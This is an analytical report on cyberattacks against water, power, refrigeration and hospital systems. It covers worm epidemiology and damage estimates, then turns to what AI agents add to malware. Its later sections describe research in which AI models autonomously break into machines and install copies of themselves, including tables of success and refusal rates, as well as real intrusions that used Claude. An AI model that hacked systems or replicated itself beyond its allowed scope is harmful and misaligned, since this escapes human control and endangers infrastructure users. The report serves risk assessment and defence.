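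Some of these changes could have done more harm than they did, because they disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without alerting anyone. At one site the intruders left the PLC program's normal functions in place and overrode only the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. This resembles Triton's attack on a plant's safety system, but the advisory describes changes to ordinary PLCs and does not report that the intruders reached a separate safety system.

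The agencies updated their warning on 22 July. Within days, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in at least 12 states reported incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Counts vary. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) cites a state-by-state table that lists 36 attacks in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July* reports a statement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems that month. The targeted systems did not necessarily stop supplying water.

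The attackers mostly changed passwords and network addresses, which locked staff out of their controllers. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the results. Low pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

The largest named victim, a utility in Clayton County, Georgia, serves 300,000 customers. Parts of the county lost water on 27 July, and the utility told people to boil their drinking water until tests showed it was safe. Service returned within hours. A spokeswoman, still awaiting a report on the cause, could not confirm that the intruders had got in through PLCs (AJC's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?*, 2026). A treatment plant in Minnesota went offline for a few hours, according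 to Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026). Two New Jersey utilities switched to manual operation without customers noticing.

Responsibility for the July attacks is less certain than for the earlier ones. Officials suspect groups linked to Iran, and one such group claimed the attack on Minnesota, but the FBI's notice about the water utilities names no country. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, casts doubt on whether Iran's leaders ordered the attacks, because the war had damaged their communications and scattered authority among lower ranks. If that is right, a threat to retaliate against Tehran may not have reached the people who decided to attack.

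The evidence is thinner for a British case from the same summer. The *Telegraph* reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a power plant, which then shut down for four days, and that the wider power supply was unaffected. That would be the longest shutdown in the table. But the type of plant and the devices involved are not public, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). Without those details, nobody can tell whether the intruders stopped the plant or its owners did so as a precaution.

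### Where AI appears

Nothing published about the Ukrainian blackouts, Triton or the attack on Lviv suggests that the attackers used AI. The first official warning of AI-written tools for attacking PLCs in the United States came on 19 August 2026, when five agencies jointly issued NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). It reported that intruders were using AI to write scripts that could read and change the memory and program of a widely used family of Siemens controllers, and were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The targets included models with built-in safety functions.

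The agencies believe that the intruders were exploring sites and testing techniques to prepare for later disruption. They do not name a state, report any physical damage from the scripts, or explain how they know that AI wrote them. The advisory says that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed for such work. The claim is serious because the agencies have access to secret evidence, but outsiders cannot check how large the reduction was.

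In the activity the agencies describe, AI helps write the cyberweapon, but people still appear to choose the targets and decide when to act. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could attack it. AI shortens this preparation, although the weaknesses it helps them exploit already existed.

No public evidence shows that AI played a part in the July water attacks, although the attacks, like these scripts, involved Siemens controllers, and some officials suspect Iran. The attackers had no obvious need for AI, because setting a new password on a controller that has none or still has the factory one takes little skill.

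An intrusion in Mexico is a clearer example of AI use during an attack. Around the start of 2026, someone who had broken into several Mexican public bodies used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, inside the network of a water utility. According to Dragos, the model identified a server that led towards the control systems and tried likely passwords on it. The passwords failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had reached the controls. Nobody yet knows whether the model could have replaced an expert at the hardest stage, after obtaining a working password. Models can already draft plans for industrial attacks in tests, as Sabin reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026), but those tests supply information that a real intruder has to find.

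### Supermarket freezers

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers made refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets heat their contents instead of cooling them. Many of the controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss, and technicians could adjust them over the internet. Commercial freezers need a defrost function, which warms them to clear ice, and reports suggest that the attackers left it running.

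The temperature in one shop's cold room reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, which also reports fires. Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026) puts the damage at tens or hundreds of thousands of euros for affected shops. Some shops saved part of their stock because the attack reached them close to opening time or an alarm alerted the manager. The head of the Intermarché chain expected national losses of tens of millions of euros, hundreds of times less than the estimated damage from NotPetya.

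A technician near Bordeaux saw several refrigeration settings change every second, which suggests automation (Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*). A short script could do this, so the speed is not evidence of AI. Amir Preminger of the security company Claroty told the magazine that he did not consider the attack sophisticated, but he thought it was deliberate because a mistyped setting would not start a defrost.

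A similar attack followed one night in November. TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* reports that it affected 13 stores of one Irish chain and 23 of a Swedish one, eight of which had to throw food away. According to Cybernews' *Refrigerator hacks in Europe*, technicians in Belgium worked through the night to disconnect units from the network. No group had claimed responsibility. Investigators were also looking into refrigeration failures at US military grocery stores in August, though nobody had confirmed an attack there.

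Claroty had published flaws in some of these controllers two months before the French attack, and the makers had issued fixes. Danfoss said the attackers hit older systems that no longer received updates. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* notes that nobody has publicly established how the attackers got in. It also reports no confirmed attack on the refrigeration of medicines, where a night without cooling could do more harm than in a shop.

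The French attack hit hundreds of supermarkets in one night, far more sites than any earlier case in the table. GovAI sees coordinating attacks on that many sites as the main obstacle to a catastrophe on the American grid, and the French attack shows that coordination is easier when many sites use the same controller and leave it open in the same way. The FBI saw a smaller version of the problem in the water attacks, where outside contractors had set up several utilities' networks alike. Substations are more varied and better guarded than freezers, so the French attack weakens GovAI's argument but doesn't overturn it.

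### Why the effects stayed local and short

Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, told Congress in November 2026 that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized and caused minimal damage", according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Nearly every attack since 2015 has also been localized and caused minimal damage, but for different reasons.

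In Ukraine and New Jersey, people could operate equipment such as breakers and pumps by hand instead of by computer. Manual operation works while enough trained staff can reach the equipment, and it works better for one town than for 500 at once.

The layout of water systems also helped contain disruptions. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) notes that these systems are generally not connected to each other, so a disruption stays within one community. An attack on electricity transmission, by contrast, could affect several states. An attack on a single water system could still affect many people, because some systems serve millions. In 2024, government inspectors found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 large systems that together serve about 26.6 million people.

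The attackers' own mistakes were the main reason the two potentially worst attacks did not do more harm. Faulty code led to Triton's discovery, and a wrong address kept the malware in Kyiv from reaching the relays. These failures give little reason for confidence, because programmers can correct mistakes, and Triton's attackers returned after their first failure in June.

Attackers' restraint is harder to observe. Hackers who caused a fire at an Iranian steelworks in 2022 said they had taken care to protect people, and published a video in which workers appear to leave the area before the fire. According to US agencies, Chinese state hackers had by 2024 kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years without using it to cause disruption. They may have been holding back only until a war began. The Iran-affiliated intruders of 2026 look less careful, because anyone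 who turns off a plant's alarms and shutdown functions accepts that an ordinary fault may then hurt people.

No publicly known attack has yet disabled protections at many dangerous sites. Triton's attackers reached the safety controllers of only one plant, and the attackers in France reached hundreds of sites, but the main loss there was food.

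## How worms spread past their intended targets

An attacker who wants to damage many sites can break into each one, use a weakness they all share, as in the French supermarkets, or release a worm. A worm has by far the greatest reach. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 computers around the world in minutes. Its author didn't have to help it spread and had no way to stop it. Halstead and Righetti note that many worms have done serious accidental damage because they are so hard to control. They are hard to control partly because they spread so fast.

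### The arithmetic of growth

A worm spreads much as a disease does, and researchers describe both with the same equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

I is the number of infected computers, t is time in seconds, and dI/dt is the number of new infections per second. N is the total number of computers the worm can infect. β (beta) is the number of computers that one infected machine infects per second at the start, when nearly all the vulnerable ones are still clean. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable computers still clean. At first this share is close to 1, and infections double every 0.69/β seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Later, more of the worm's attempts reach computers it has already infected, and growth slows until I reaches N.

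Slammer attacked Microsoft database software. In its first minute the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). That makes β about 0.08 per second, or one new infection per machine every 12 seconds. If the worm starts on one computer and N is 75,000, the equation gives the time it needs to infect 90 percent of them:

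t = ln(9 × 74,999)/β ≈ 13.4/0.0815 ≈ 165 seconds

The 9 is the ratio of infected to clean computers at the end, and 74,999 is the ratio of clean to infected computers at the start. So the worm should have needed less than three minutes to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable computers. It would have infected fewer than 1 percent of them in the first 80 seconds, and an administrator who noticed it then would have had about a minute and a half to respond.

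Slammer actually took about ten minutes, because it overloaded the networks it travelled on. Early in the outbreak, each infected computer tried about 4,000 addresses per second. At that rate, 75,000 computers would have tried 300 million per second, but the total peaked at a little over 55 million because copies of the worm were competing for the same bandwidth and some networks had failed. The equation treats β as constant, but Slammer's β fell as the worm spread.

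Even ten minutes was far too little time for people to react. Code Red, a worm that infected 359,000 computers in July 2001, had a doubling time of 37 minutes, which by the same calculation gives about 13 hours to reach 90 percent. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, while Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and could be sent without waiting for a reply. Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that by then it had infected almost every computer it could. The article concludes that defences against such worms must work automatically.

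The Slammer worm carried no destructive payload, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and disabled both part of Bank of America's cash machine network and data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. It sent itself to random addresses, so nobody had targeted an emergency service.

### What patching changes

Patching a computer removes it from N, the number of vulnerable computers. If a worm picks addresses at random, as Slammer did, patching also lowers the infection rate β, because fewer of the worm's attempts reach a vulnerable computer. In that case β is roughly sN/A, where s is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per second and A is the number of possible internet addresses, about 4.3 billion at the time. For Slammer this gives 4,000 × 75,000/4.3 billion, or about 0.07 per second. That is close to the measured 0.08, and the estimate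 may be low because 75,000 was a minimum count of the infected machines.

The table shows what the equation predicts would have happened if owners had patched some of those 75,000 computers before Slammer's release. The predictions leave out the congestion that slowed the real worm.

| Share patched in advance | Computers still vulnerable (N) | Doubling time | Time to infect 90 percent of them |
|---|---|---|---|
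| None | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | Under 3 minutes |
| Half | 37,500 | 17 seconds | About 5 minutes |
| 90 percent | 7,500 | 85 seconds | About 23 minutes |
| 99 percent | 750 | 14 minutes | About 3 hours |

Patching half the computers halves the number of victims but delays the worm's spread by only a couple of minutes. People have time to act only when nearly everyone has patched. Microsoft had issued the patch months before Slammer spread, but tens of thousands of owners had not installed it.

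Owners now install patches faster than they did then. Halstead and Righetti cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took about 100 days to install a patch. They think that 90 percent of users of common software now patch within two weeks to three months, though they found little recent data. Industrial plants are likely to be slower.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to cause widespread disruption. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and did not mean to damage anything. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he designed the worm to use little computing time. It checked whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, usually left it alone. But Morris worried that administrators would set their computers to falsely report a copy, so he made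 the worm install itself anyway one time in seven.

Morris had badly underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same computer. Machines filled up with duplicates until they became very slow or crashed. The usual estimate is that the worm reached a few thousand computers, about 10 percent of the internet at the time, but this is a rough guess because nobody had an exact count of the infected computers or the total. The epidemic equation would not have helped Morris much, because it counts each infected computer once and his mistake was about the number of copies on each.

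Morris and a friend then sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. Morris had fully lost control of his program, since he wanted to stop it and knew how but could not get the instructions to the people who needed them in time.

### The leaked NSA exploits

The two most damaging worms on record appeared within seven weeks of each other in 2017, and both used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost.

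The NSA had the EternalBlue exploit by 2012 at the latest. Its analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. EternalBlue attacked an old Windows file-sharing feature and gave complete control of a computer over a network, without a password or any action by the user. These properties made it ideal for a worm, and about 400 million computers were vulnerable. The NSA used it for espionage for at least five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

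A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. In early 2017 the agency finally warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. Potential victims had about two months to patch before WannaCry followed on 12 May, and about three and a half months before NotPetya on 27 June.

It is less clear that the leak made both worms possible. Halstead and Righetti point out, as evidence that it did, that no other major worm had appeared since 2009. But they also consider the possibility that North Korea and Russia, which they hold responsible for the two worms, had comparable exploits and kept them for spying. A published exploit becomes less useful as people patch, so an attacker loses little by using it. They think this explanation is more plausible for Russia than for North Korea. Work on NotPetya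 had begun in December 2016, and its developers may have had the NSA tools by February, before the public could get them.

The leak also did not enable everyone to release a destructive worm. No lone hacker released anything comparable in the months that followed. Someone built EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools, but it had no destructive payload, and its author shut it down within weeks after the press noticed it.

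### WannaCry

WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It searched local networks and the internet for computers to infect, and infected about 230,000 in roughly seven hours. The United States has charged three North Koreans with creating it.

Before encrypting anything, the worm tried to reach a gibberish web address, and it stopped if the address worked. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed the address and registered it for a small fee. After that, new infections did little harm except on computers that could not reach the address, for example because a firewall blocked it. The check was a strange feature for an extortionist to include, because anyone who had looked at the code could have done what Hutchins did.

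Nobody outside the operation knows why WannaCry had a kill switch. Its creators may have wanted a way to stop it. Hutchins suspects, from errors in the code, that the worm escaped before it was ready. The ransom scheme also looks unfinished, because the attackers could not tell which victims had paid, and very few did. If Hutchins is right, the attack began by accident, and stopping it depended on another mistake and one alert researcher.

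### What happened in English hospitals

WannaCry's best-studied victim, England's National Health Service (NHS), was not a specific target. The *Investigation* by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, found that the worm affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care. NHS England's *Lessons learned review* (2018) explains that later corrections would lower the number of trusts to 80, and that the counts may be too low because they rely on organisations' own reports. The government counted more than 19,000 cancelled appointments and operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *WannaCry Cost NHS £92 Million*.

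*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to compare the week of the attack with other weeks that spring, and infected trusts with the rest. Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients per day, with planned admissions down 9 percent and emergency admissions down 4 percent. They also cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. Total hospital activity across England hardly changed, because other hospitals took in the patients the infected ones turned away.

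The study found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, which is reassuring but does not prove that the worm caused no deaths. The margin of error for infected trusts was about a tenth of a death per trust per day, or some 20 deaths over a week at around 30 trusts, so the study could have missed a smaller number. It also counted only deaths inside emergency departments. At least 139 people with possible cancer had urgent appointments cancelled, and any harm to them would have appeared much later and elsewhere in the records.

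WannaCry's low death toll also depended on how many hospitals stayed open. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that if the worm had infected every NHS trust, emergency departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients that week, rather than the actual 3,800. Patients would have had few unaffected hospitals to go to, and the researchers say nobody knows what would have happened. The low death toll is therefore weak evidence about what a worm would do if it disabled most of a country's hospitals at once.

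### NotPetya

The attackers who released NotPetya tried to limit where it spread. Halstead and Righetti attribute it to Sandworm, the Russian military unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts. The attackers compromised M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used, and delivered the worm through it. NotPetya then spread only inside the networks it had entered, and did not search the open internet as WannaCry had.

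These limits failed because company networks cross borders. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, and NotPetya spread from that computer and nearly wiped all of the company's data. One crucial backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before. The worm also hit many companies in Russia. Its ransom demand was probably a disguise, since paying could not have recovered the files.

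Patching gave less protection against NotPetya than it had against Slammer. NotPetya could collect passwords from an infected computer and use them to log in to others on the same network, including patched ones. One unpatched computer could therefore expose a whole company. N in the equation included many computers whose owners thought patching had protected them.

NotPetya may have infected about 670,000 computers, three-quarters of them in Ukraine. That estimate comes from one anonymous expert, who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. Hospitals were among the victims, as they had been in May. NotPetya encrypted virtually every Windows computer in one group of Ukrainian hospitals and infected every one in an American hospital network.

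Stuxnet did little harm outside Natanz because its payload checked for the right equipment before acting. NotPetya instead had limits on how it spread, and its payload destroyed data wherever it arrived. Once those limits failed, nothing else protected bystanders. A check on the payload is therefore a more reliable way to contain a worm's damage than a limit on its spread.

The need for such precision has limited how much physical harm worms have done. A payload that wipes Windows computers works in any office, but one that breaks centrifuges has to fit the plant. The Morris worm, Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya spread widely but carried no code for industrial controllers. They affected the physical world only because hospitals, shipping lines and emergency services could not work normally without their computers. An AI agent that adapted its payload to each plant might cause physical damage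 at many sites, but no known worm has done this.

### How much the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti's estimates of $10 billion for NotPetya and about $1 billion for WannaCry are both rough.

A 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues added up the NotPetya losses that eight firms outside Ukraine had reported, $1.8 billion in all. It then compared those firms' customers with similar companies and estimated that the customers had lost another $7.3 billion in revenue. The total of $9.1 billion leaves out losses in Ukraine, but it may overstate losses elsewhere because some of the lost sales will have gone to competitors or taken place later. A different method, which starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the national cost, gives only $2.6 billion.

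The WannaCry figure is even less certain, because it is extrapolated from losses at English hospitals. Ghafur and colleagues valued the hospitals' lost activity at £5.9 million. The health department estimated that the attack cost the NHS £92 million, mostly for restoring computer systems. Halstead and Righetti's best guess, which starts from the lower figure, is about $1 billion worldwide. But they calculate that if the NHS's losses were typical of the world economy, the two British figures would imply worldwide losses of $4.4 billion and $68 billion respectively. They consider $1 billion to $4 billion the credible range.

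They then estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have done damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. This figure is a judgement based on several calculations whose results differ widely.

If WannaCry infections had kept doubling every 1.2 hours after Hutchins stopped the worm, at a constant cost per computer, the damage would have reached $66 billion after six more hours and $3.9 trillion after 13, according to one calculation. Halstead and Righetti rightly reject the higher results. After 13 hours the worm would have infected 444 million computers, more than the 400 million that were vulnerable before the patch. The epidemic equation, with the same growth rate, gives about 210 million. The growth rate is also doubtful. A worm that starts on one computer and doubles every 1.2 hours infects only about 60 in seven hours, so WannaCry must have started on thousands of computers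 or spread much faster at first. If it was already slowing down when Hutchins stopped it, the calculation overstates the damage that would have followed.

Two other calculations scale up statements by Ukrainian officials. The finance minister said that NotPetya had cost Ukraine 0.5 percent of its annual output, and the same share of world output would be $408 billion. Another official said that the worm had destroyed 5 percent of the country's computers. Halstead and Righetti estimate that replacing the same share of the world's computers would cost $25 billion, although their inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, come to $50 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called the official figures "rather arbitrary".

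Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published the most detailed estimate in 2019. It described three scenarios in which a ransomware worm spreads by email and encrypts tens of millions of computers, at a total cost of $85 billion to $193 billion. Lloyd's did not fully explain how it calculated the lost revenue. The scenarios work out to about $2,600 to $2,800 per infected computer, while Halstead and Righetti put the figure for NotPetya at about $17,000.

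Halstead and Righetti settle near the Lloyd's range because owners would have had time to disconnect and patch their computers in a longer outbreak, and because costs do not rise in step with infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest adds less to the cost. Security has also improved since 2017, and newer versions of Windows blocked much of what these worms did. For a worm released today, they use $10 billion as a lower bound and $150 billion as a rough upper bound. They caution that nobody without access to classified information can say how well current defences would hold against a worm designed to beat them.

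## What AI agents add to malware

Older worms can enter a computer only by the methods programmed into them. A worm can carry several exploits, as EternalRocks did, but the set does not change after release. Defenders who obtain a copy can identify the exploits and fix every flaw they use.

An AI agent can work without such a list, because it can search each machine for weaknesses. In 2026 two research groups showed that software of this kind can spread between machines on undefended test networks. There is much less evidence that AI can supply the engineering knowledge an attacker needs to damage a plant.

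### The limits of patching

Suppose software makers have issued patches for ten flaws, and owners have installed each patch on 90 percent of computers. A worm that uses one of the flaws can infect the remaining 10 percent. Software that can use any of the ten can infect every computer missing at least one patch, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. This assumes that missing patches are scattered at random. In reality, some owners install nearly every patch and others very few, so the true share would lie between 10 and 65 percent. In the epidemic equation, N becomes larger, and no single patch can reduce it much.

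Some weaknesses have no patch because they are the owner's mistakes, such as a factory password that nobody changed or a file of login details that anyone on the network can read. NotPetya exploited one common weakness when it collected passwords, but most such mistakes differ from site to site, and finding them has usually taken a person.

Guan and colleagues argue that the expense of tailoring an attack to one victim has protected many organisations, because skilled teams save such attacks for valuable targets. Worms spread widely at little cost but succeed only where their exploits happen to fit. Malware that tailored its own attacks would adapt to each victim and still cost little to spread.

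### A worm that uses the machines it captures

Guan and colleagues built a prototype and released it on isolated test networks to find out whether such malware is possible. Their paper is a preprint still under peer review, and they have withheld parts of the method to avoid helping criminals.

Each network had 33 virtual machines, a mix of servers, workstations and small connected devices running many versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started the worm on one machine, gave it no information about the network's layout or weaknesses, and left it alone for seven days.

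The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers designed the worm to install another copy of the model whenever it captured a machine with a GPU, and to let captured machines without a GPU send their queries to those copies. The worm needed no account with an AI company, so no company could cut off its access to the model.

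On average, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (Guan and colleagues put the share it gained control of at 73.8 percent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent. The higher figure seems to count only machines where the worm had found the weakness.)

The worm identified the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts but gained control in only 44 percent, mostly because the attack code it wrote contained errors. Copies of the worm made up for this by retrying machines where earlier attempts had failed. If every attempt had an independent 44 percent chance, at least one of three attempts on a machine would succeed 82 percent of the time. But real machines vary in difficulty, and the spread slowed as the worm ran out of easy ones.

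Three more machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the published information about these flaws, which included instructions for exploiting two of them, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It could use this information at once, whereas WannaCry appeared two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Owners who take weeks to install a patch would be exposed to such a worm for most of that time.

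The worm spread more slowly than older worms. Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, while this worm's spread over seven days was roughly linear at first and then levelled off. The experiment may even overstate its speed, because the researchers had too few GPUs to run every network separately and served all the worm's queries from a shared pool. In a separate test of GPU capture, the worm set up a working model on the new machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

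The worm would have had a much harder time on a defended network. None of the 33 machines ran antivirus, intrusion detection or an active firewall, nobody was monitoring them, and all of them were vulnerable. On a real network, the worm would have to find the few vulnerable machines among many secure ones. More than half of its attempts failed without consequence in the laboratory, but each failure could set off an alarm in a monitored company. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a criminal would add one.

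The experiment also does not show that a novice could build such a worm. The researchers wrote extensive software around the model to organise its memory, supply guidance and handle the routine parts of copying. They believe this software is why a small model did so well at a task others had thought beyond it. However, they had to apply their expertise only once, and every later copy of the worm used the result.

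### Models that copy themselves

A few weeks earlier, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had tested a simpler form of the same idea in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, they instructed a model on one machine to break into a second and install a complete AI system there, including the model's parameters and the software that runs them. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions. The table gives results for seven of the ten models they tested.

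| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

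Only the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own parameters, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The open-weight models also used different supporting software and handed the copying to a second agent, so the equal scores of Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 do not mean the two are equally skilled.

Breaking in was often easier than getting a copy to work. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse, but only six of those runs ended with a working copy. Most of the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 therefore came from getting better at setting up software on an unfamiliar machine. This is an ordinary system administration skill, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve it.

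Air and colleagues also ran a chain across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. It broke into the second and installed a copy of itself, which broke into the third, and so on to the fourth, using a different flaw at each step. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. This demonstration does not give a success rate, but if each step succeeded 33 percent of the time, as in the table, three in a row would succeed about 4 percent of the time. A worm can keep spreading even if many chains break, as long as each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it.

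Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took with the median of ten days that companies need to detect an intruder. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because that median includes intruders who take care to stay hidden, and a self-copying model has to move a lot of data. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, while NotPetya was a few hundred kilobytes. But companies that work with AI routinely move files that large, so the transfer would not look suspicious everywhere.

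The targets were easier than those in Guan and colleagues' experiment. Each target had one simple flaw, no defences, and a web application that stored login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The instruction also included the target's address. Outside the laboratory, a model would have to find machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle. Guan and colleagues' worm partly avoids this obstacle because one captured GPU can serve many ordinary machines.

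### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models on longer attacks. One of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

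A second network, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed there at first, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts, the newer version's true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent.

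Cooling Tower is the strongest public evidence here that a model can carry an attack all the way through a simulated industrial network. Like the two worm experiments, it has no defenders. AISI's networks are also small, and the model starts with access and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is now building networks with active monitoring. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. In RAND's tests, one model saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the same target, which suggests that an incomplete clean-up could give the next attacker a head start.

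Models are quickly getting better at hacking. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete 80 percent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated three months earlier. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then exceeded that faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI can no longer use this test to find the limit of the model's abilities.

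Mythos Preview is not an open-weight model, so a worm like the Toronto prototype could not carry it. How soon such a worm could carry a similarly capable model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, while open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind. If that gap holds, an open-weight model about as capable as the first Mythos Preview should appear by around the end of 2026. It might need several GPUs, which would reduce the number of machines a worm could run it on.

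### Attack plans for water and power

In October 2026 Frenos, which sells security for industrial systems, published tests of ten AI models on planning attacks against such systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports 16,980 tests, 2,520 of which asked for a complete attack plan. Three commercial models produced plans that Frenos judged workable in 89.5 to 92.9 percent of attempts.

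The other models did far worse. Sabin reports that three more models that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded in 18 to 32 percent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36 percent and the best American open-weight model in 5 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or tell whether the weaker models lacked the knowledge or refused more often.

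A 90 percent success rate at planning attacks is much less alarming than the same rate at carrying them out. Frenos gave the models information about the targets that a real intruder would have to collect, and ran everything in simulation. The company acknowledges that the models sometimes left out important steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the tests do not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. Frenos is also a security company, and gains customers when such threats look serious. But Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the setup was fairly simple and that better supporting software could have improved the scores.

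AI agents can struggle to carry out an attack even when they know or are given a way in. The worm in Guan and colleagues' experiment found the right weakness nearly twice as often as it exploited it, and the newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in fewer than a third of its attempts. These numbers are not directly comparable because the models and tasks were different.

### What people still did in a real campaign

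Real intrusions show how much work attackers hand over to AI models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had been using it to spy on companies and governments. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work of the intrusions.

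People still controlled the campaign. Anthropic's full report describes autonomous operations "with human supervision". Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Claims "90% Autonomous" AI Hacking Campaign* quotes the company as saying that people stepped in at four to six critical decision points. Whoever makes those decisions controls where an operation goes, even if software carries out nine-tenths of it. The campaign was espionage, so it did not involve a cyberweapon as defined here. An attack with the same division of labour would be only partly autonomous.

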